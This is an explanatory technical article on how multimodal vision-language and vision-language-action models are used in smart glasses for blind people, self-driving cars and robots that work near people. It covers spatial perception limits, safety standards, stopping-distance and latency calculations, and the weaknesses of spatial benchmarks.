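# Using multimodal AI models in smart glasses, self-driving cars and humanoid robots: scene understanding and safety assurance

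## What these systems do and how they perceive a scene

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, usually images or video together with text. A vision-language model (VLM) is a multimodal model that outputs text about the images it receives. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output movements, such as a car's path or a robot's joint commands. Companies and research groups now build these models into smart glasses for blind people, self-driving cars and robots that work within reach of people.

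All these uses depend on scene understanding, which means knowing what is present, where it is, how it moves and what it means for the task. Spatial understanding is the part that covers position, distance, direction, size and motion, and mistakes in it can injure someone directly. For example, a blind pedestrian could fall if told that stairs are farther away than they are, a much more serious error than mistaking a spaniel for a terrier.

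### Three settings

FOX 13 News' *Meta smart glasses helping visually impaired people gain independence* describes a centre in New Port Richey, Florida, where people with vision loss learn to use the glasses. The wearer asks, "Hey Meta, what am I looking at?", and hears a description of the scene, including furniture and other objects. Wearers can also hold a running conversation with the glasses based on live video, and the instructor, Scott Wilson, who is legally blind, says this can help someone find a pill on the floor. Finding a pill is harder than describing a room, because the answer has to give direction and distance accurately enough for the wearer to reach the pill. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) lists reading text, identifying objects and describing the wearer's surroundings as everyday uses, and these mostly require no measurement.

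On May 8, 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. It stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car-enthusiast site AutoSpies gives these details of Waymo's recall filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees on the outline. Waymo found that its software had not fully kept the command in force while the officer was out of view, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo's cars had been able to recognise such gestures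 since at least 2019, when CNET's *Waymo self-driving cars can now respond to traffic cops' hand signals* reported on a video of one waiting for an officer's wave at a junction with dead traffic lights.

A humanoid robot that hands a knife to a person has to offer the handle. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, use this example to show that a robot handing over an object needs to consider both its shape and what the recipient is about to do with it. Their method, which they developed for mobile robots in general, uses a VLM to generate varied images of a hand holding the object for the intended task. As the person's real hand moves, the robot compares the hand's pose with these images and uses the best match to infer how to present the object.

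### Inform, hint, control

How much harm a wrong output can do depends on what can check it before it leads to movement. In smart glasses, the model informs a blind user, who then decides how to move, drawing also on a cane, hearing and memory of the place. This is a safeguard, but a weaker one than a sighted user would have, since they could check the output by looking.

A model that gives *hints* passes its output to another controller, which has its own information and controls the movement. Waymo uses its VLM this way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of police hand signals at a collision. The VLM interprets the signals, while faster components drive the car because VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own. The knife-passing robot also uses its model's output as hints, since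 it treats the generated hand poses as candidates until it has compared them with a real hand.

In the *control* role, the model outputs the movement itself. *GIVE* (2026), for example, presents a VLA that picks up the object a person points at and delivers it. The model takes images from a head camera and a wrist camera, along with a spoken or written instruction, and outputs the position and orientation of the robot's gripper and a command to open or close it. In driving, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios also pointed out that the industry standards Waymo wants favour Waymo itself, as the company with the longest record.

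The type of device does not determine what its model is used for. Two robots that both hand things to people use their models quite differently. This matters for anyone reusing evidence from one system to assess another, because the same error can have different consequences. If a spoken description puts a parked van half a metre too far away, the user's cane may hit the bumper sooner than expected. The same error in a gripper's target position sends the gripper to where the recipient is standing.

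### From pixels to tokens

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model converts into lists of numbers (vectors). To use an image, the system must convert it into vectors of the same kind. The usual method comes from the Vision Transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches (Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan, 2025, *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy*).

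Take a small image of 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder cuts it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for every pixel in each of three colours. The encoder multiplies these by a matrix it has learned in training, which gives one vector per patch, and adds a code for the patch's place in the image. The vectors then pass through layers of attention, in which each one takes up information from the others:

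$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Every patch contributes a query (a row of $Q$), a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The layer compares each query with all the keys, divides the resulting scores by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and uses a softmax to turn them into weights that add up to one. The patch's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. The vector for a patch of dark blue cloth can therefore encode that the cloth is part of a sleeve, and that the sleeve belongs to an officer with a raised arm.

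Another component converts the finished patch vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this component a bridge network in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. Some models have no bridge and instead learn images and text as one stream of tokens from the start. The language model receives the image tokens with those of the question or instruction and produces its output one token at a time. The output tokens form a sentence in smart glasses and can represent movements in a VLA.

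The tokens this procedure produces may omit facts about the scene. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, reports a case in which the application correctly identified flyers and a map but could not read the text on them at a distance. Low resolution is a likely reason. With a camera whose focal length equals 1,000 pixels, a 1 cm letter on a flyer 4 m away is 2.5 pixels tall in the image, a small part of one patch.

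A single image also omits what happened earlier. Once traffic hides a police officer, a model that receives only the current frame has no record of the officer's order to stop, so the designer must supply earlier frames or store the order. The May crash shows that a system can classify a gesture correctly and still fail at the task. Press accounts do not attribute the lapse to any one component, so the crash is not evidence against Waymo's VLM in particular.

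### Why one camera does not fix distance

The place of a patch in the image corresponds to a direction from the camera. Distance is a different matter. For a simple camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Double both $H$ and $Z$ and $h$ stays the same. With $f$ = 1,000, an adult of 1.8 m standing 10 m away is 180 pixels tall, and so is a toddler of 0.9 m at 5 m. The geometry of one image cannot tell these apart, and the same holds for the scene as a whole: a perfect scale model, photographed from proportionally closer, gives the same picture.

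In practice, a model can often make useful distance estimates from one image because it has other cues. It can distinguish adults from toddlers by their faces and proportions, and doors come in standard heights. If the system knows how high the camera sits above flat ground, it can calculate an object's distance from the point where the object touches the ground. But each cue depends on an assumption about the world and fails when that assumption is wrong, as with an unusually small car, a life-sized figure on a poster, or a sloping road.

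Ordinary training also does not push a VLM to get measurements right. Much of its training material pairs images with captions, which people write to say what a picture is about. Someone might write "A man walking his dog across the street", but hardly anyone would add that the man is 7 m away and the dog half a metre to his left. A model can therefore match such captions very well without representing distances in metres. Data that contain geometry are harder to find, and Mehta and colleagues name the scarcity of comprehensive 3D datasets and the difficulty of aligning dense 3D data with text as significant obstacles.

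### What other sensors and maps add

A second camera removes the ambiguity of scale. If two cameras sit a known distance $B$ apart and an object's image shifts by $d$ pixels between them, the object's distance is $Z = fB/d$. Precision falls quickly with distance. With $f$ = 1,000 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, an error of one pixel in matching the two images moves an object at 2 m by about 4 cm, and an object at 20 m by about 4 m. Cameras this close together are therefore better suited to measuring depth within a robot's reach than over a car's braking distance. A single moving camera can also measure depth by comparing successive frames, provided the object has stayed still and the system knows how far the camera has moved.

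Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 m away. The result is a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Waymo claims millimetre precision for its lidar. The points have no colour, so the car needs cameras to read traffic lights and signs. Radar adds the speed of other objects and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that would obscure a camera's view.

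Waymo also gives its cars high-definition maps, which it treats as one more input, a kind of memory. Once a car has located itself on the map, it has the layout of the road even in poor visibility and can use its computing power for what is new. The map won't show recent changes, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago, until it is updated.

Robots often use RGB-D cameras, which record both colour and depth for each pixel. Mehta and colleagues note that researchers call such data "2.5D" and convert it into a point cloud for grasping, where exact shape matters. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a single camera, so any distance in their spoken descriptions depends on the cues described above.

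A multimodal model may not receive data from every sensor on the vehicle. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design in which one encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time, while the VLM uses camera data. Precise distance measurements therefore reach the driving decision without passing through the VLM. A safety assessor needs to know which inputs each component receives before assuming that lidar data supports any of the VLM's outputs.

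### From tokens to a trajectory

A VLA uses the same internal vectors that would otherwise lead to a sentence. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

$$\mathbf{a}_t = H(F(\mathbf{x}\mid\theta))$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is everything the system takes in at time $t$ (images, perhaps lidar points, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", the vehicle's own speed and steering angle). $F$ is the VLM with its learned parameters $\theta$, and $H$, here no longer a height, is an "action head" that converts the VLM's vectors into an action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The action may be a steering angle with throttle and brake values, but often it is a trajectory, the planned path given as positions at successive times:

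$$\mathbf{a}_t = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

With $\Phi$ = 10 points half a second apart, the plan covers the next five seconds.

Designers can build the head in several ways. The model can write the path as tokens, just as it writes words. To allow this, the designer divides each coordinate's range into steps and assigns a token to each step. With 256 steps across 64 m, the steps are 25 cm apart, so rounding can shift a coordinate by up to 12.5 cm. A regression head avoids this rounding by outputting the numbers directly, but it can fail when several paths are good. If human drivers pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, a head trained to minimise its average error can output a path between the two, towards the obstacle. Generative heads refine random noise step by step into one path, which lets them represent both options. Other heads score a set of trajectories that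 the vehicle can physically drive and pick the best.

No head corrects errors in the object positions that $F$ encodes. If the vectors from $F$ place a cyclist at 12 m when she is at 8 m, the chosen trajectory can stay within every steering and acceleration limit and still hit her.

The last step differs when the VLM supplies hints. Hu and colleagues describe "dual-system" designs in which the VLM produces guidance, as text or vectors, and a separate planner turns it into movement while enforcing physical and safety constraints. In Waymo's system, both encoders feed a shared decoder that generates the trajectories, so a hint doesn't have to be readable text.

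### The case for using these models

Given their weak spatial foundations, these models appeal mainly for their handling of rare situations. Conventional driving software detects objects, predicts their motion, then plans. Hu and colleagues criticise this design because the hand-made interfaces between stages often fail in complex or unusual scenes, and because early errors grow in later stages. A detector with a fixed list of categories also has to assign everything it finds to one of them. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be free, so by geometry alone the car could drive past. A VLM trained on a broad range of images and text can connect flames with danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

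The same breadth is useful in the other settings. One participant in the diary study asked the application how a blind person would change the black ink cartridge of the printer in front of him, a question nobody would have written a category for in advance. Scheidemann and colleagues want their robot to handle combinations of object and task that it has not encountered before.

Police and road crews improvise as well. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an opinion piece for the motoring site InsideEVs, describes the rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold traffic back. Drivers who have never seen one tend to slow down and stay behind. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a Waymo car tried to overtake, briefly driving onto the shoulder to do so. Hogan argues that driving is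 as much a social activity as a matter of rules. If he is right, a longer list of rules and object types will not be enough.

That is a reason to want broad scene understanding, but whether current models provide it has to be tested. The burning vehicle is a company's illustration, given without a count of successes. Waymo's design includes such a model, and its cars still had trouble with closed roads. Its June 2026 defect filing with the US road-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), states that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Rivers counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. The June filing gives two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which a better model might fix, or the software may have wrongly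 prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, which can happen even when a car identifies every cone correctly.

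## Working out how accurate and how fast the model must be

The accuracy a model needs depends on the injuries its errors could cause. The developer first sets the model's role (inform, hint or control) and its operating conditions (the places, weather, speeds and users the system is for). The developer then lists the ways someone could get hurt under those conditions. For each injury, the developer identifies the spatial fact the model would have to get wrong, then calculates how large the error can be, and how late the answer can come, before the injury becomes possible.

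*The missing link* (2021) describes how to build a safety argument for perception software by working backwards from a crash, such as one involving a self-driving car turning left across oncoming traffic. The car could crash if it started its turn when an oncoming vehicle was too close to stop. It might do this because it failed to detect the vehicle or misjudged its position or speed. Analysis and experiments can establish which sequences of these errors would cause the crash. The model doesn't need to identify the vehicle's colour correctly, because getting it wrong wouldn't lead to the crash.

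*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends writing a specification that states, for each driving situation, how far away the system must detect something, how uncertain it may be and how quickly it must respond. For pedestrians, the specification should also list the conditions that make detection harder, including lighting, occlusion and clothing.

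A long list of hazards also needs an order of priority. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, estimate the risk from a hazard $h$ as

$$R(h) \approx f_e \, p_h \, (1-p_a)\, L$$

where $f_e$ is how often people are exposed, $p_h$ the probability of a hazardous event during exposure, $p_a$ the probability that the person can avoid harm, and $L$ the severity. A blind pedestrian who can't see a van coming has a lower $p_a$ than a sighted one, so the same model error carries more risk. The formula also shows what can be done besides improving the model, since a fence lowers $f_e$ and a slower robot lowers $L$. Yang and colleagues warn that it needs real probabilities. Multiplying scores from one to five gives a number that means very little.

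### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A fault is a malfunction, such as a loose camera cable or a programming mistake that makes the software do something its designers did not intend. ISO 26262 is the standard for faults in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functional insufficiencies, which cause hazards even though nothing is broken. Either the specification omits something the situation demands, or the system works as designed but performs too poorly. ISO gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example and says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

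Most errors of multimodal models are functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system errs even though no component has failed. When a VLM mistakes a toddler at 5 m for an adult at 10 m, the camera is working, the model's parameters are intact and the processor has calculated correctly. A self-test at start-up would find nothing, a spare computer running the same model would give the same wrong answer, and component failure rates don't help predict such errors. The developer has to search for the features of a scene that set off the hazard, which ISO calls triggering conditions, and then improve the model, add a sensor or narrow the operating conditions.

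The distinction is not always clear, and ISO concedes that one could consider functional insufficiencies systematic faults. Waymo's May crash could be either. If the design required the car to follow an officer's order until another gesture replaced it, and the code dropped the order early, that was a fault. If the specification didn't cover an officer who disappears behind traffic, that was an insufficiency, and fixing the code for this case would not show what else was missing from the specification. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, so developers of smart glasses and robots who use the distinction are applying it outside the standard's scope.

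### A walker with smart glasses

A person walking at 1.3 m/s who waits 3 s for an answer moves 3.9 m, more than the width of a traffic lane. If they asked "What's in front of me?", the answer describes a place they have largely passed. A ten-word answer spoken at 150 words a minute then takes another 4 s, in which the walker covers a further 5.2 m.

The simplest remedy is to change the operating conditions. If the glasses are only for questions the wearer asks while standing still, a 3 s wait is annoying but seldom dangerous, provided the scene isn't moving. Glasses meant to warn people as they walk must meet a much harder requirement.

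A long cane finds kerbs and steps about a stride ahead, but it passes under a branch at head height. Suppose the camera can pick out the branch from 5 m and the user walks at 1.3 m/s. The walker needs about 1 s to take in the warning and stop, which uses 1.3 m, and the developer allows 0.5 m for the model overestimating the distance. That leaves 3.2 m, or just under 2.5 s, for everything from capturing the image to finishing the spoken warning. A system that takes 3 s would be too late even with a perfect distance estimate, because the walker would cover 3.9 m before the warning ended and have only 1.1 m left of the 1.3 m needed to stop.

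### A car at 50 km/h

A car moving at speed $v$ travels on unchanged during the delay $T$ and then brakes at deceleration $a$, so its stopping distance is

$$D = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² covers 13.8 m while braking to a stop. A delay of 0.5 s before braking adds 6.9 m, for a total of about 21 m, while a delay of 2 s adds 27.8 m, for a total of about 42 m. If a pedestrian is 25 m away when she first comes into the camera's view, the car with the 0.5 s delay stops about 4 m in front of her, and the car with the 2 s delay reaches her at 50 km/h, before it has begun to brake.

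Those 4 m are also about the largest overestimate of distance the car can tolerate if the planner starts braking when its estimate is 25 m. The error in her sideways position must be limited too, because the car must know whether she is in its lane. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) says that errors of about 1 m, half the width of a lane, typically lead to safety violations, but stresses that no threshold is valid for every situation.

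General-purpose models are far too slow to drive at road speeds. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them drive a Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park, at commanded speeds of at most 3.5 m/s. The median time between a model's previous action and its next driving command ranged from 4.9 s for GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 s for Claude Fable 5.1. By the time Astra acted on a camera image, the car had typically moved about 4 m since the image was taken. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 m in 4.9 s. Astra finished the course on its second attempt, so long delays are manageable at walking pace with a safety driver ready to brake.

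Purpose-built driving models are faster, though Hu and colleagues describe inference in under 50 ms as a requirement that has yet to be met. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.7 m in 50 ms. Whether a particular car needs inference that fast depends on how much of its 0.5 s the sensors, planner and brakes use.

Checks on the model's output also use up this time. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a method that extracts visual evidence to make answers more reliable. It generally adds less than a second, but on one benchmark it added 1.3 s for one model and about 3 s for another. The car travels 42 m during the longer delay, so it can't wait for this kind of check before braking.

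The model can take longer to respond when it only supplies hints. If a burning vehicle comes into view 150 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car has about 9 s before it must start braking to stop in time. A VLM that needs 3 s to interpret the flames is fast enough, as long as another component handles any pedestrian who steps into the road in the meantime.

### A robot arm beside a worker

For industrial robots, a formula already exists. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops so that it never comes closer to a person than a protective separation distance. The method comes from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) incorporated most of its requirements into the current edition of ISO 10218-2, which puts the separation distance in Annex L, a mandatory part of the standard. Yang and colleagues write the distance as

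$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The terms are as follows:

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking.
- $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, an allowance for a body part reaching into the space before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
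- $Z_r$ is the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

With constant speeds $v_h$ for the person and $v_r$ for the robot, a reaction time $T_r$ and a constant deceleration $a$, this becomes

$$S_p = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The reaction time includes sensing, perception, model inference, communication and the start of braking. Yang and colleagues assume a person moving at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², and a total of 0.33 m for the last three terms of the distance formula. If perception, including inference, takes 0.1 s and the rest of the reaction takes another 0.1 s, the required distance is 1.90 m. If perception takes 1 s instead, the distance grows to 4.24 m, because the person and robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s.

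Yang and colleagues also imagine a workstation with only 1.5 m available. The robot could work there with the fast perception if it slowed to about 0.7 m/s. No speed is low enough with the slow perception, because the person alone covers 1.76 m before the robot begins to react.

A VLA's reaction time can also be longer than its inference time. If the model needs 0.3 s per decision and a person steps into view just after it captures an image, the person won't appear until the next image, 0.3 s later, and the model then needs another 0.3 s to respond. Many robots keep their motion smooth between decisions by having the model output a "chunk" of several movements at once, but they may still take 0.6 s to respond to the person.

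The inputs matter as much as the formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates a distance of only 0.35 m for a slow arm, partly because it assumes that people in its small workspace move at no more than 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m. A humanoid's stopping time varies with where it is in its stride and how it keeps its balance, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the longest time measured.

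ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) notes that ISO 10218-1:2025 explicitly excludes consumer products and service robots intended for interaction with the public. The physics is the same in a home, but a developer of home robots has to justify the inputs without the standard's support, and a running child can exceed 1.6 m/s.

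### What misses and false alarms cost

A model can reduce its misses by reporting danger on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. If a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm $C_F$, the system should react whenever the probability $p$ of a real hazard satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a hazard is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should react once the model's estimated probability of a hazard reaches about 0.1%. If a miss is only twenty times as harmful, the threshold is nearly 5%. These thresholds work only if the model's probabilities match how often hazards are actually present.

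In driving, false detections and missed detections can both injure people. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there, alongside failing to detect a pedestrian. Suppose a car brakes this way at 50 km/h while another follows 10 m behind at the same speed, and the driver behind takes 1 s to react. The second car travels 13.9 m before it starts to brake, so if both cars brake equally hard, they collide.

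A false alarm from smart glasses usually makes the wearer pause, which is dangerous in the middle of a crossing. The greater harm may build up over weeks, as a wearer who has stopped for many branches that weren't there starts to ignore the warnings. A missed hazard endangers the wearer immediately, especially if the cane cannot find it either.

The main effect of a false alarm on a fixed robot arm is lost production. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 15,000 s in which an arm moved objects near a person. The arm finished 41 laps with a conventional controller, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at constant speed. It finished 994 with a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could swerve. Some of that gain came from swerving, which can itself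 be a hazard, so the gap overstates how much production is lost through caution alone. The gap still explains why a factory would be tempted to loosen a setting that stops the robot too often.

### Tolerances for the worst relevant case

A low mean error can hide a dangerous mistake. If a model misplaces 99 pedestrians by 0.1 m and one by 8 m, its mean error is 0.18 m. The calculation for the car assumed a dry road. If the car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 26 m to stop even with a 0.5 s delay, and it hits the pedestrian 25 m away. The developer must therefore require earlier detection or a lower speed in rain.

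Benchmarks often set their thresholds differently. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores VLMs on driving scenes and sets the "acceptable" error at the 75th percentile of errors made by a group of baseline models. For distance from the car, this is about 39%. The car that brakes when its estimate reads 25 m would hit the pedestrian at about 22 km/h if that estimate were 39% too high. The threshold is useful for ranking models, but worse baseline models would have made it looser.

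Yang and colleagues point out that keeping 99% of responses within the deadline does not guarantee safety. At that rate, a robot that decides ten times a second would miss a deadline every ten seconds on average. They ask for either a proven upper limit on delay or an independent fallback that acts in time when the model is late. *LAVQA* (2025) studies delay in self-driving cars that ask humans for help. In a right-turn scenario in that paper, when the delay was 300 ms or more, the system never registered high risk before the collision.

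The developer must also say how often the model may exceed the tolerance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) combines a target failure rate for the whole vehicle with the probability that a perception error occurs in a dangerous situation. For highway driving, it concludes that severe misses must be rarer than one in 10,000 for the vehicle to match human drivers' rate of severe accidents. That figure depends on misses being equally likely at every speed, which may not be true, according to the paper.

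The miss rate understates the danger of consecutive misses. At ten images a second, missing a pedestrian in one frame delays a car's reaction by 0.1 s, but missing them in ten frames in a row delays it by a full second, in which the car travels 13.9 m at 50 km/h. Misses caused by functional insufficiencies are not independent, because the unusual coat or low sun that hid the pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next. Long runs of misses are therefore more likely than they would be if each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, in which case ten in a row would almost never happen. The requirement should limit how long the system can overlook a person, as well as the share of frames in which it does.

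The table uses the example figures from this section. A real system would need its own measurements.

| Setting | Hazard | Spatial fact | Tolerance | Required delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses, walking at 1.3 m/s | Walker hits a branch at head height | Distance to the branch, visible from 5 m | Overestimate of at most 0.5 m | Under 2.5 s from image to end of spoken warning |
| Car at 50 km/h, dry road | Car hits a pedestrian | Distance ahead, visible from 25 m, and position across the lane | Overestimate of at most 4 m; sideways error well under 1 m | 0.5 s from image to braking |
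| Robot arm at 1 m/s, person 1.9 m away | Arm strikes a worker | Distance from the robot to the nearest body part | Position uncertainties and intrusion distance within 0.33 m in total | 0.2 s to start of braking, including 0.1 s for perception |

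## Testing what a model knows about space

Once developers know how large a spatial error can be before someone gets hurt, they also need to know how often the model exceeds that limit. Testing usually starts with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images or videos with questions and known answers. They cost little to run and make it easy to compare models. But their designers didn't build them around a particular hazard, so a tester can't use a benchmark score to determine whether a walker will hit a branch.

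### The questions and the scoring

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices and factories. In the layout tasks, the model counts objects, picks the object nearest to another, gives a direction from a stated standpoint or plans a route. In others, it estimates measurements such as the size of an object, the area of a room or the distance in metres between two objects. One task tests memory for the order in which objects appeared. Counting can be hard because a video may show the same chair from several sides, and the model has to recognise it as one chair.

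For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share of correct answers. For numbers, VSI-Bench uses mean relative accuracy:

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.5,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An answer within 5% of the truth gets full marks, and one off by 50% or more gets none.

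The score doesn't show whether a model stays within a tolerance. A distance estimate gets 30% of the marks whether it is 39% too high, which would make the car at 50 km/h hit the pedestrian, or 39% too low, which would only make the car brake early.

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine several photos of one place. Many of its 21,154 questions are about objects that are out of sight in a given photo, such as what lies behind a plant. *OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 50 types of question that range from driving-exam items to predicting where a hand holding a kettle will move next.

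For robots, *Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 five-option questions built from recordings of robot arms filmed by several cameras at once. Half the tasks concern space, such as finding the same object in two camera images, and half concern action, such as choosing a path the gripper could follow. The paper also lists Ego3D-Bench, whose 8,600 template-based questions test navigation from several views but don't cover robot manipulation.

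### Scores at publication and in 2026

People scored 79% on a 400-question sample of VSI-Bench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 45.4% on the full set. People's lead was large on layout and order, where they scored 94% to 100%, and much narrower on measuring sizes and distances. Small models with special spatial training have since come close to the human average. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73.0% for a model built on a 4-billion-parameter VLM, and *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3% for one with 10 billion.

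On MindCube, guessing scores 32%, and the best of the 17 models tested at publication reached only 47.6%, far below people. General-purpose models have improved quickly since then. *SpatialCLI* (July 2026) reported scores of 70.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later that year, *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on MindCube-Tiny, a 1,050-question subset. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 83.9% and Tencent's Hy4 90.6%.

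The same models scored only 56% to 57% on ViewSpatial, where many questions require seeing the scene from someone else's position. Other tests also show uneven results. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) compares people with GPT-5.4, which predates GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 83% on navigation questions, but GPT-5.4 scored 77% on judging depth, against 100% for people, and 43% on the relations between objects, against 89% for people. Averaging these scores would hide the weakness that matters most to a particular product.

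The gap between people and models was larger on OmniSpatial and MV-RoboBench. People scored 92.6% on OmniSpatial, and the best model at publication, OpenAI's o3, scored about 56%. On MV-RoboBench, people scored 91.0% and GPT-5 scored 56.4%. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) similarly found GPT-5 unusually strong across eight benchmarks but well below people. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and MindCube shows how quickly such scores go out of date. A tester can't infer from them how GPT-6 Astra would do on the same questions.

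### High scores without spatial understanding

In VSI-Bench's counting task, the right answer is "2" for 53% of the questions. A program that ignores the video and always answers "2" scores 62%, according to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds the benchmark to remove such flaws. The score is this high partly because the scoring rule gives "2" 40% of the marks when there are three objects. Size questions have a similar weakness, because a model can guess that a bed is about 2 m long without using the video.

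The answer key also had errors, because it came from 3D scans in which some objects were missing or the wrong size. The questions were based on the full video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, which may not show the object in question.

*ReVSI* remeasured objects in 381 scenes and wrote separate question sets for different numbers of frames. Proprietary models did as well as before or better, so VSI-Bench had underrated them. Open models' scores fell by up to 40%. Models with extra spatial training gained much less over the versions without it than they had on VSI-Bench, and some got worse at particular tasks. These results are a reason to doubt that a small model scoring 73% on VSI-Bench is nearly human. *SpatialSpeak* uses ReVSI as its main benchmark for spatial reasoning, which is a better basis for comparison than VSI-Bench.

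Fu and colleagues instead examined a model's internal vectors. They froze the VLM Qwen3.5-4B and trained a small probe to predict from those vectors where each part of each photo lies in 3D, relative to the first photo's camera. The probe recovered 61% of the points in the first photo but only 11% of the points in the other photos, which a model can locate only by relating the photos to each other. Reinforcement learning on spatial questions raised the model's MindCube-Tiny score from 46% to 77%, but the probe then recovered only 16% of the points in the other photos.

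A probe can miss information that a model stores in a form the probe can't read, but the models' answers supported the probe's result. Models with ordinary spatial training correctly answered 53% to 57% of questions about how the camera had moved between two photos. Every wrong answer put the second camera on the opposite side.

### Height in the image as a cue for distance

Models also have a shortcut for judging distance. If a level camera is at height $c$ above flat ground, a point at height $y$ and distance $Z$ appears

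$$\frac{f(c-y)}{Z}$$

pixels below the horizon. With $f$ = 1,000 and the camera at 1.6 m, a mark on the floor 4 m away is 400 pixels below the horizon, and one 8 m away is 200 pixels below it. The farther mark is higher in the image. This is a good cue for things that stand on the ground. It fails for the branch at head height. A branch 2 m away and 1.8 m up appears 100 pixels *above* the horizon, while the middle of a bin 6 m away, half a metre off the ground, appears 183 pixels below it. A model that treats "higher" as "farther" would conclude that the branch is behind the bin.

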